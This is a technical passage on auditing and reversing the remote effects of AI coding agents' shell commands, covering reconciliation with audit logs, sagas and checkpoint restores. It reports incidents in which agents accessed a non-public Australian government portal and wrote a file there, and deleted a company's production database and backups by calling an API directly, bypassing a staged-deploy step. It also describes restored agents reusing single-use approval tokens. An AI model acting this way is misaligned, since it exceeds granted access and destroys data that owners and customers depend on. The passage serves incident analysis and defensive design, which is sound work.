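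The remote system's account normally comes from an audit log, which a service keeps so that its customers can see who changed what. A typical entry has the time, the account, the action and the object, and often the sender's IP address and client program. Most audit logs record only some events. AWS's CloudTrail, for example, records changes to a customer's machines and settings by default, but records writes to individual stored files only if the customer turns that on. The other source is the remote system's current state, such as the issue, package or customer record itself.

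### The procedure

1. Fix the time window and the identities. The window starts with the session's first command and should run well past the last one, because background commands and jobs that a server accepted with status 202 can finish later. The identities are all the accounts and tokens that the session could have used, including any token left on the machine, as in the Railway case.
2. List the mutating requests. The method rule gives a first list, from which the investigator removes harmless POST requests and to which they add any changes the rule missed. Requests that the server refused or never answered stay on the list.
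3. Fetch the remote system's audit log for those identities, and the present state of every object that the requests mention. Save both with the time of the fetch, because log entries expire and the state can change.
4. Match each request to the remote changes it caused.
5. Explain what is left over on either side, and mark anything that nobody can explain.

In step 3, the investigator has to search by identity as well as by object. Looking up only the 40 customers in the capture of (e) can confirm those 40 updates but would miss an update to any other customer.

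In set notation, let R be the recorded mutating requests in the window, and S the changes that the remote system reports for the same identities. Matching produces a set of pairs,

M ⊆ R × S

where (r, s) is in M if request r caused change s. The leftovers are then

R-only = {r ∈ R : (r, s) ∉ M for every s ∈ S}

S-only = {s ∈ S : (r, s) ∉ M for every r ∈ R}

The definition uses pairs because requests and changes don't always correspond one to one. A push that moves two branches makes two changes in one request, while a POST sent twice with the same idempotency key makes at most one change.

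### What a match or a leftover means

A match means that the request arrived and the remote system made a change in response, but that change may no longer be in place. A match is only as reliable as the evidence linking the two items, and a pair that agrees only in time may be a coincidence.

An item only in R is a request without a reported change. Often the server refused the request, the record already had the requested value, or the service doesn't log that kind of change. The remote entry may also be late, expired, or filed under another account. A captured 403 response is enough to explain the missing entry, but a 201 needs more investigation. In that case the server reported creating something that the investigator now can't find, and someone may have deleted it since.

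An item only in S is a change with no recorded request, and it usually deserves attention first. The agent's traffic may have bypassed the proxy, or the recorder may have lost an entry. There are also innocent explanations. A colleague or a build service may have used the same token, a job scheduled before the session may have run during it, or the service may have made the change itself, as when GitHub closes an issue because of a pushed commit.

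Some changes may be in neither set. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and their method gives a rough figure here too. If the two records miss changes independently of each other, and the matches are one to one, the number missing from both is about

|R-only| × |S-only| / |M|

Suppose a company matches 470 changes over a month and finds 30 genuine changes only in R and 10 only in S. The formula estimates that 0.6 changes escaped both records, so probably at most one did. But the formula assumes that the two records miss changes independently, which is often untrue. If an agent pushes over SSH to a small server that keeps no log, both records miss the push. Use of SSH and missing logs tend to occur together, so the true number could be much higher.

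### Matching keys, from strong to weak

| Key | What it identifies | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The server's request identifier | One request | The response never arrived, or the audit log leaves the identifier out |
| Idempotency key | One intended operation, across all attempts | The server ignores the key or doesn't show it in its log |
| Object identifier, ideally with a version or hash | One object and its content | Someone else made the same change to the same object |
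| Time and address | A set of candidates | Clocks differ, or several sessions share an address or a token |

A request identifier is the strongest key for matching the capture to the remote system's log because the server creates a new one for each request, and it can appear in both records. CloudTrail entries, for example, include it. Some services instead accept an identifier from the client, and a script could send the same one with many requests, so the investigator should check that the identifiers in the capture are unique.

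A matching object identifier doesn't prove that the agent made the change. If the capture and the audit log both record customer 1041 changing to "suspended", a colleague may still have made the change through the website. Commit identifiers and archive hashes are better evidence of the content, but they don't prove who sent it either.

How well time works depends on how busy the token is. If other users of a token make λ changes a minute, and the investigator accepts any entry within τ minutes on either side of the request, the expected number of unrelated candidates is

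2λτ

With a tolerance of three seconds (τ = 0.05), a build system's token used for 30 changes a minute gives, on average, three unrelated candidates for every request. A token used for one change an hour gives fewer than 0.002, so a match by time is nearly as convincing as one by object identifier. This is a practical reason to give each agent a separate token.

### Clocks, shared tokens and missing entries

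Before matching records by time, the investigator has to know how far apart the proxy's and the server's clocks are. HTTP responses usually have a Date header with the server's time, to the second. Suppose the proxy sent the push request in (b) at 14:31:41.2 and received a response dated 14:31:44 at 14:31:41.6. The host's clock read between 14:31:44.0 and 14:31:45.0 at some moment between the sending and the receipt, so it was ahead of the proxy's by between 2.4 and 3.8 seconds. The investigator can apply the same correction to (d), which went to the same host ten minutes later but never got a response. However, a content delivery network in front of the service may write the Date header, and its clock may differ from that of the machine that writes the audit log.

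When a developer and an agent share a token, S contains the changes made by both. The IP address and client program in the audit entries may be enough to tell their changes apart, unless both work on the same laptop with the same tools. The investigator then also needs an outbound record of the developer's commands, which most companies don't keep. Asking the developer is quicker and often works if the session was recent.

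Audit entries can also arrive late. CloudTrail usually delivers them within about five minutes but doesn't guarantee it. To check whether the log has caught up, an investigator can make a harmless change after the session, such as adding a label to a test issue, and wait for it to appear. Its appearance is decent evidence, but not every service adds entries in order, so it is worth fetching the log again the next day. Waiting too long risks losing entries, since GitHub keeps Git events in its audit log for only a week.

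Some remote systems offer no log. The investigator can then check the system's present state to confirm changes they already know to look for. For (e), that takes 40 GET requests. Finding unexpected changes is harder, unless the API can list records by when they were last updated or the company has an earlier export to compare. Notification emails and invoices sometimes help. Otherwise, the investigator can send the request identifier to the service's staff, who may have internal logs. If none of this works, the captured response is the only evidence of what the server did.

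### The invented session, reconciled

The method rule flags 44 requests in the session. One is npm's audit, which changes nothing, so R has 43 items: the push, the publish, the issue and 40 customer updates. The company keeps the three levels of record described earlier, and the table shows how much of R can be checked with each one.

| | Connection log | CONNECT entry | Full capture | Remote system's account | Result |
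|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) `npm install` | Mostly downloads; a small upload is possible | Registry's name; a publish would look the same | Only GETs and the audit, so nothing to match | No version published at this time | No change found |
| (b) `git push` | Upload to the code host, matches by time | Matches by time | Both commit identifiers match | `main` moved from 4f1c0a9e to b82e6d1f at 14:31:44 | Confirmed |
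| (c) `npm publish` | Upload to the registry, matches by time and rough size | Matches by time | Version and archive hash match | 2.3.1 published at 14:36:06 | Confirmed |
| (d) `curl -X POST` | Request probably left, matches by time | Host contacted, matches by time | Project and title match; no response | Issue 88 created at 14:41:23 | Unknown outcome resolved: created |
| (e) `sync_status.py` | One connection, bytes for about 40 requests | One connection | 40 customers and values, of which 37 match | 38 status changes | 37 confirmed, 3 only in R, 1 only in S |

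Of the 41 items in S, 40 match items in R. The three updates that appear only in R requested a status the customers already had, and this API logs only changes of value. An investigator can confirm this from the customers' histories, which show that the last change to the same status was in October.

The change that is only in S concerns customer 1177. The script suspended this customer at 14:52. At 14:58, a colleague who thought the suspension was wrong set the status back to "active" by hand, using the same token from an address in the company's office. An investigator who checked only the present state would have found the customer active and concluded that the script's update had failed.

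When the remote log is this good, even the connection log is enough to attribute most of (e), because the 37 confirmed changes all fall within the 8.7 seconds of the script's connection and hardly anyone else uses the token. The full capture adds the three requests that changed nothing, and proof that the script sent each value. The full capture matters much more when the remote log is poor. If the customer-records service offered no log, an investigator with only a CONNECT entry would not know which customers to look up.

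### Settling the timed-out POST

Command (d) is the only one for which the agent's own records leave open whether anything happened. The investigator, or the agent itself, can ask the code host:

```
GET /repos/acme/widgets/issues?creator=acme-agent&state=all&since=2026-12-01T14:41:00Z
```

The query includes `state=all` because someone may already have closed the issue. The response contains issue 88, with the title from the captured request and a creation time of 14:41:23. Allowing for the host's fast clock, that is when curl sent the request, so the host created the issue immediately but was slow to reply.

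Two such issues in the list would probably mean that someone had repeated the request. An empty list would be harder to interpret, because the request may never have arrived, the host may still be working on it, or someone may have deleted the issue. Querying the list of issues instead of using the search function helps, because search indexes often lag behind. The agent should then repeat the query after the longest time that the host can spend on one request. GitHub stops after 10 seconds, so waiting a minute there leaves a comfortable margin. The agent should send the POST again only if the list is still empty.

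If a service doesn't support idempotency keys, the agent can put a random string in the body of each issue it creates. Searching for that string later identifies the issue even if a colleague has reported the same bug under the same title.

### Whether anyone wanted the change

Reconciliation can establish that command (e) suspended customer 1041, but not whether anyone had asked for the suspension. In its May 2026 account of how it runs Codex, OpenAI says that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting or a connection attempt, and that the security team has to work out why.

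OpenAI combines alerts from security software on staff machines with Codex logs. After an alert, its AI triage agent reads the logs, which include the users' prompts. Without those prompts, the agent would have little to compare an action with. The agent then passes its analysis to human staff, who classify the case as expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something to escalate.

For (e), the same 40 lines of capture could fit any of the three verdicts. If the user had asked the agent to suspend customers with overdue bills, and the script's input file listed them correctly, the changes were expected. If the file was a month old, the changes were a mistake. If the user had only asked for a new package release, someone needs to find out quickly why the script ran at all.

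OpenAI gives no figures for how often the triage agent is right. The approach also needs an alert to start it, and a Python script that contacts a permitted host might not cause one. Reconciliation could instead start the same inquiry from an unexplained change in S. The prompt is good evidence of what the user wanted, but an agent's explanation of an action is weaker evidence of what led to it. None of these logs come from the remote system, so they can't replace the comparison with it.

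### The Medicare statistics portal

An Australian case illustrates the comparison when one organisation has the outbound record, another has the server, and neither publishes what it holds. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent obtained non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with figures on the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access happened during the company's internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline, based partly on emails that a minister tabled in parliament in November, and reports that the agent's task was to research medical spending.

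| Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 04:00 to 05:00 | The agent retrieves data from the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a review of past runs |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | They start to test whether the reported vulnerability exists |
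| 15 September | They confirm that it does |

Most accounts date the access to 18 June, which is the date in Universal Time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), from a news site that follows AI incidents, gives the gap between access and notice as 84 days. That count takes the June date from one time zone and the September date from another, and in Australian time the gap was 83 days. The error doesn't affect the story, but the same error when reconciling records could put a request and its log entry on different days.

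R was in OpenAI's archives for almost two months before anyone found the relevant part. Services Australia held whatever its server had logged, but that log was of little use for reconciliation because the agency had apparently not noticed anything and had no reason to look in it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

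The main dispute about remote effects was whether the agent had written files to the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that, according to archived versions of the website, the portal had saved a dated image in a temporary folder whenever a visitor requested a chart, since at least 2018. An agent that only requested charts would therefore have created new files. OpenAI wouldn't specify which files the agent had written, Services Australia didn't respond, and by 25 September neither had released the agent's activity logs. Outsiders had neither R nor S and could check the claim only against the web archive.

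OpenAI wrote in an email of 10 September, which later became public, that the model was able to "create and read back a small test file on the server", as quoted by Information Age. So by OpenAI's own account, the agent wrote at least one file that was not a chart. The published accounts don't make clear whether Albanese meant this file, whether there were also chart images, or whether the test file was still there when the agency looked. A list of the server's files with their creation times would probably answer all three questions.

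The email also reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted data or set up lasting access. This finding comes from the outbound side, so its strength depends on how complete OpenAI's records were. Services Australia's tests on 14 and 15 September confirmed that the vulnerability existed, but not what the agent had done with it. The agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny, although the original email had offered supporting evidence.

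The government later ran a rapid review with its cyber agencies and Services Australia, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations but not the findings or the report. Albanese told reporters there was a clear indication that the agent had obtained no personal details. This agrees with OpenAI's email, but the evidence behind his statement is not public. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information taken from the portal has since been made public, and that it is still unclear whether the access broke any law.

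*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI knew of the access in mid-August but waited because it wanted to give the government a full account. Kwon told the October hearing that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The delay matters for reconciliation because early notice lets the remote system's owner save its logs before they expire. If the agent had pushed to a GitHub repository instead, the audit entry for the push would have been gone more than two months before the email arrived. Australia now plans to require AI companies to report such incidents quickly, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026).

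OpenAI's search of its old records is also expensive. In early October the company put the cost at more than US$500,000 a day. The review uses AI models, running on some 7,000 graphics processors, to go through about 50 petabytes of data. The cost works out to about US$3 per processor-hour, roughly an ordinary rental price, so it probably covers little besides computing. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, and it expected the review to take months.

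Even at that rate, some cases took a long time to find. OpenAI's agents had also accessed non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website in June, but the company did not discover this until 29 September, about seven weeks after documenting the Medicare case. It informed the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). A compact log of mutating requests, sorted by host as the agents ran, would presumably have been far cheaper to search, but it would have missed read-only requests.

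## Why can the records not reverse the effects?

After the reconciliation, the company knows which customers were changed by command (e), but the changes are still in place. Undoing them takes new requests, and some effects can't be undone by any request. Reversal returns the remote system, and everything that depended on it, to the state before the action. Compensation is weaker because a new action only offsets the earlier one without erasing it, as a refund offsets a charge.

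Changes to local files are much easier to reverse. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save an agent's state at checkpoints and can restore it later. One of them, the agent Hermes, can copy the project's files to a separate Git repository before it writes to any of them, and the user can restore the copy with one command. This works because the harness has the old content and can write it back without anyone's permission. It also helps that usually nobody else has used the new version yet.

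### The argument against reversal

Five premises support the claim that an outbound record can't reverse a remote effect:

1. A request usually contains the new value but not the old one.
2. Many operations have no inverse.
3. The remote system belongs to someone else, who has to permit the repair.
4. Other people and programs may already have acted on the change.
5. Nobody can recall information that others have received.

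They don't all hold for every command, and some are easier to get around than others.

The problem of the old value is partly mathematical. A request that changes something acts as a function f, which turns the remote state s into f(s). The capture contains f, and often f(s) in the response. Someone who wants to reverse the change needs s, and can calculate it only if no other state would have given the same result. Many of the requests in (e) set a billing status to "suspended", so

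f(active) = f(overdue) = f(suspended) = suspended

and the result doesn't reveal the old status. This is the easiest premise to get around, because a push contains the old commit identifier and an earlier GET can supply a customer's old status.

Knowing the old state doesn't help if the service has no request that restores it. Someone who deletes a storage volume can create another, but it will be empty. npm never lets a package reuse a version number, and no request can recall the emails that a code host sent about a new issue. Most ordinary field updates can be reversed, though, because a second PATCH can restore the old value.

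Permission to make a change doesn't always include permission to reverse it. A token that can push to a branch may not be allowed to force-push it back to an earlier commit, and a company may be unable to unpublish a package that other people's packages depend on. A company that suspects misuse will probably revoke the agent's token first, and will then need another credential for the repair. These limits matter least when the company has an administrator's account on the remote system.

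The effects on other people are harder to deal with, and they grow with time. Suppose the customer-records service locks suspended customers out. Setting them back to "active" at 16:00 restores their access but doesn't undo the hour they were locked out. Restoring the old status can also overwrite later changes. If a colleague closed customer 1041's account at the customer's request at 15:30, it would reopen the account. An `If-Match` header would make the API reject that request, but a person would still have to decide what the status should be.

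*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) explains why such repairs spread. If the sender of a message returns to a state before it sent the message, the receiver has to return to a state before the message arrived. Otherwise their combined state includes a message that was received but never sent, which is impossible in a correct run. If the receiver has sent messages since then, their receivers may have to go back too, and in the worst case every machine returns to its starting point. For an agent's push, the chain of receivers includes build services, other companies' machines and people's inboxes.

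A company can't take back leaked data. It can replace a leaked token, which makes the leaked copy useless, but it can't replace a customer's address or its own source code. It can ask a recipient to delete the data, but it has to trust that the recipient does so.

### Output commit

Elnozahy and colleagues use "the outside world" for everything that can't be relied on to roll back after a failure. Their examples are a printer, which can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has dispensed. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends the output, whatever fails later. This is known as the output commit problem.

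The solutions save the necessary information to storage that survives a crash before releasing the output. This takes time, so the survey treats the delay in output as one of the drawbacks of a recovery method. The saved information ensures that the sender recovers to a state consistent with what it has already sent, but it does not take any output back.

An egress proxy can implement part of this rule by saving each mutating request before forwarding it. After a crash, the company knows that the request may have gone out. The agent may not have this information unless someone gives it the record.

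### Sagas

Compensation also has an established theory. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were concerned with long database transactions, which make shorter ones wait. Their solution was to split a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect at once. If the sequence stops after step j, the database runs a compensating transaction for each completed step, starting with the latest:

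T₁, T₂, ..., Tⱼ, Cⱼ, ..., C₂, C₁

The Main Thread's *The Saga Pattern* gives an online order as an example. The steps create the order, reserve the stock, charge the customer, schedule the shipment and send a confirmation email. The compensations cancel the shipment, refund the payment, release the stock and cancel the order, but the email has no compensation. The compensations run in reverse because later steps tend to depend on earlier ones, so it makes sense to stop the shipment before releasing the stock.

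According to Garcia-Molina and Salem, compensating transactions "amend a partial execution", which is less than restoring the earlier state. Because each step takes effect immediately, other transactions may have used its result before the compensation runs. For example, a customer may have missed a rent payment before getting a refund.

A shell command comes without the compensations that the designer of a saga writes in advance, so someone has to work out after the session that the compensation for (d) is to close issue 88. The record is useful because a compensation has to identify what it compensates. A refund request, for example, needs the identifier of the charge, which is normally in the captured response.

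### Undo with the server's cooperation

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a system that did use a log of requests to undo damage. A proxy in front of an email server recorded every user action that changed or displayed something. If an administrator misconfigured the spam filter and mail disappeared, they could rewind the whole server to an earlier time, repair the filter, and replay the recorded actions.

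The log alone was enough for the replay but not for the rewind. An entry for a deleted message contains the message's identifier and the user's intention to delete it, so it can't be used to restore a message that arrived before the log began. The rewind relied on a separate storage system underneath the server, which could take snapshots every ten minutes, hour, day and week. An egress proxy has no such storage system underneath the servers the agent contacts.

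The overhead was reasonable. With 10,000 simulated users, the proxy added from 62 milliseconds for an empty mail delivery session to 484 milliseconds for a typical mail reading session. The log would have grown by an estimated 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users. Rewinding took nearly ten minutes, mostly because the storage system couldn't return to an earlier snapshot without destroying later ones, so the researchers copied files instead. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original peak traffic.

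Even with full control of the server, Brown and Patterson couldn't change what users had already seen. If the replay altered or removed a message that someone had read, the system compensated by putting an explanation in the mailbox. They didn't try to unsend email that had already been sent to other servers, which they call the most challenging of users' problems.

*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, a later system that handles changes that spread from one web service to another. Each service logs its requests and keeps old versions of its database rows. When an administrator cancels a bad request, Aire rolls back the affected rows and reruns the later requests that depended on them. It then sends other services repair messages, which can replace or delete a past request, add one that should have happened, or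 correct a past response.

If the customer-records service ran Aire, the company could ask it to delete each of the 40 requests in (e). Aire puts each request's identifier in a response header, so a capture would contain the identifiers that the repair messages need. The service would still decide whether to allow the repair, and it could refuse if the company's credentials had expired.

Chandra and colleagues adapted three existing applications to Aire by changing fewer than 100 lines in each, and recovered from four attacks they had constructed. For one application, a question-and-answer site, Aire used 19% to 30% more processor time and stored 6 to 9 KB per request. The service's owner has to provide the extra processor time and storage, and a client can't install Aire on someone else's server. If a service doesn't run Aire, the system can only notify the administrator of the repair it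 couldn't pass on.

### Restoring the agent can repeat the effect

After a bad session, an operator may want to restore the agent's machine to a checkpoint. That brings back the machine's files, and sometimes the agent's memory and running programs, but the remote systems stay as they are. In the model of Wu and colleagues, the result combines states from two different times:

X = (agent's state at the checkpoint, outside world now)

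If the operator restores the agent to 14:40, just before (d), the agent has no memory of the request, sends it again and creates issue 89. If the outbound log was on the restored disk, the restore also removes the first request from the log, so the log needs to be stored somewhere the restore doesn't touch.

The agent can also lose the only means of undoing a change. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that requests a new cloud credential and crashes before it saves the credential's identifier. After the restore, it requests and manages a second one. The first credential stays active, and nobody knows to revoke it.

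An idempotency key doesn't reliably prevent this, because a language model may choose a different key when it rewrites the request. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by some of the researchers behind AgentSight, reports a test of this with Claude Code's own checkpoints, an open-weight model and a simulated bank that rejected repeated transfer references. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate transaction, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The test is small, but the mechanism is simple, and the researchers found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

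A restore can also bring back a used approval. In a second test, an agent restored to the moment after a manager's approval reused its single-use token for another action. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the token's signature. A server that kept a list of used tokens rejected the reuse.

Changing the order in which the agent acts and saves its progress doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed remote resources, and caused a failure between the action and the save.

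| Order | Typical error after recovery | Workflows that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Act, then save | The agent repeats the action | 90 of 96 |
| Save, then act | The agent skips an action that never happened | 93 of 96 |

The failure always came at the worst moment, so these figures don't show how often agents make such errors in practice. The agent lost track of a lasting external effect in 2.3% of 1,735 runs of ordinary benchmark tasks. That rate is low mainly because few of the tasks had such effects, and it would probably be higher for agents that push code or update customer records all day.

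Much of the recent work on agent checkpoints tries to restore more of the agent's environment or restore it faster. CRAB chooses what to save based on the effects the operating system can observe, DeltaBox restores files and processes quickly, and AgentRewind saves the agent's context together with its environment. None of them can restore other companies' servers. Rollback is also still rare in the wider field. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

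Zheng and colleagues propose using the record to keep an agent from repeating irreversible calls after a restore. Their system, ACRFence, would log every irreversible tool call outside the state that gets restored. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call had the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the saved response instead of sending the call. If it differed, for example in the recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of the session. The researchers haven't built this yet, and the model could misclassify a call, whether by mistake or because the call was manipulated.

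NovaFabric, the recorder for agent runs, has a stricter mode for examining old sessions, called mocked replay. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, this mode supplies recorded results to the rerun program and stops with an error if the program does anything different. Like replay in a debugger, it repeats the agent's steps without repeating their effects, and it does not undo the original effects.

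### When the old state does come back

People often reverse remote changes. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of companies in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action. The survey presumably counts refunds and corrections as reversals, but some reversals do restore the old state. In the most common of these cases, the remote system had kept what was needed to restore it, and the record only helps people find it.

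| Recovery | What the remote system kept | What the outbound record can add |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring an old version of a stored file | The earlier content | The file's name and the time of the change |
| Undoing a soft deletion, which only marks data as deleted | The data, until a deadline | The object's identifier and the time left |
| Refunding a payment | The transaction and a way to send money back | The charge's identifier and the amount |
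| Restoring a branch after a forced push | The lost commit, unless it survives only in a clone | The commit's identifier |

If an agent overwrote a file by mistake an hour ago and nobody has read it since, restoring the old version may fully reverse the effect. The record can shorten the repair from a day of searching to five minutes, but it would not help restore the file if the storage service kept only the latest version.

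Some captures are exceptions because they contain the data needed for recovery. If the agent downloaded a document before deleting it and the proxy saved the response, the company can upload the document again, provided the remote system accepts it. The restored document may have a new address, which would break links to the old one. Earlier GETs can also supply old values for (e).

### Holding requests until someone approves them

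A proxy can also hold a request that would change a remote system until a person approves it. If the person refuses, the proxy never sends the request, so there is nothing to reverse. Ghosh's Tracekit Box holds connections to unknown hosts for approval in the same way.

Holding works well for asynchronous actions such as mail delivery, where the sender continues without waiting for the result. Brown and Patterson's server told senders at once that a delivery had failed, but typically kept trying for four hours before it sent the final rejection. If an administrator fixed a configuration mistake during those hours, the mail would then arrive normally. Brown and Patterson had no such window for actions whose results a user sees immediately.

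Most API calls from a shell command are in the second group. In (d), curl waits at most 30 seconds. If a reviewer needs a minute, curl times out, and the proxy has to discard the request because the agent may already have sent another. In (e), the script waits for each response before it sends the next request. At 20 seconds per approval, the 40 updates would take more than 13 minutes, and few reviewers would stay as careful through the last one.

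The proxy could return a made-up response to keep the program running, but it can't determine what the server would have returned. If a script creates an issue and then adds a comment to it, the second request must include the issue's number, which the server assigns only when it processes the first request.

Aire partly solves a similar problem. When a repair makes an application send a new request to another service, Aire immediately gives the application a stand-in response that reports a timeout. Once the real response arrives, Aire reruns the affected part of the application with it. This depends on Aire's ability to roll the application back and run it again. The method can't work with curl, because curl has exited and the agent has moved on by the time the real response arrives.

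Holding the whole command, or having the remote system hold the changes, is often better. The script in (e) could first print its 40 planned updates for a person to approve together, then send them without interruption. Abdelwahab describes a similar feature at Railway, where changes made in the dashboard collect in a list and take effect only when someone deploys them. Because the service itself holds the changes, it can answer each request normally. The agent that deleted the production volume bypassed this step by calling the API directly.

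### The five commands classified

A change is reversible if the old state can be restored before anyone has relied on the new one. It is compensable if a later action can offset its harm, and final if nothing can.

| | Available repair | What remains | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) `npm install` | Delete the installed files | The registry's knowledge of the project's dependencies | Reversible |
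| (b) `git push` | Move `main` back to 4f1c0a9e | Fetched copies, builds, emails | Reversible at first, then compensable |
| (c) `npm publish` | Point `latest` to 2.3.0, deprecate 2.3.1, release 2.3.2 | The used version number and all downloaded copies | Compensable |
| (d) `curl -X POST` | Close issue 88 | Notifications | Compensable |
| (e) `sync_status.py` | Set 36 customers back to their old status | Lost access, messages to customers | Compensable |

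The number for (e) is 36 because three of the 40 updates changed nothing and a colleague has already corrected customer 1177. The old values come from the customers' histories, which the customer-records service keeps.

These classes depend on the content and on time as well as on the command. If the archive in (c) contained a customer list, nothing done to the version afterwards would undo the disclosure. The push in (b) stops being reversible once a build service deploys it, which may happen within a minute. Repairing a harmful release can also be urgent even though the repair is incomplete, because each further install adds to the harm it cannot undo.

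### PocketOS and Railway

The customer in the Railway case was PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the account of its founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane said a single API call deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups. The outage lasted 30 hours.

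The deletion looked final by the classification above. The request contained the name of the operation and the volume's identifier, but no data. Abdelwahab confirms that the API offered no way to undo a deletion at the time, although the same deletion in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway first suggested that it couldn't recover the database or any backups. Railway restored the data later that week, apparently in full.

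The recovered data came from a copy that Railway held. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups of every customer's data, even for those who haven't set up backups, but doesn't say outright that PocketOS's database came from one of them. According to a reply on Railway's support forum, the data was recovered from a snapshot. A full capture of the agent's traffic would have given Railway the volume's identifier and the time of the deletion, but no data from which to rebuild the database.

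So the data was recoverable, although neither the request nor the API indicated this. The 30 hours of lost business could not be recovered. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to its API, so an identical request could now be reversed within that time. An investigator can't tell from the captured request alone whether a deletion is reversible, and so should ask the service's owner immediately, before any remaining copy expires.

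Other Railway customers have been less lucky. In denseflux's *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, an agent setting up a new program gave it the address of the production database instead of the new database, and the program overwrote the production data. The customer's plan didn't include backups, and Railway's automated reply was that the company doesn't restore data after actions like this.

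In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer posting as docrocket-mad asked for the same kind of recovery that PocketOS had received, after an SQL command deleted the tables in their database. According to the accepted reply, Railway's safeguards cover deleted volumes, but here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. The customer had copied the database's files before restarting anything and was trying to rebuild the tables from the write-ahead log, where the database server records each change before applying it.
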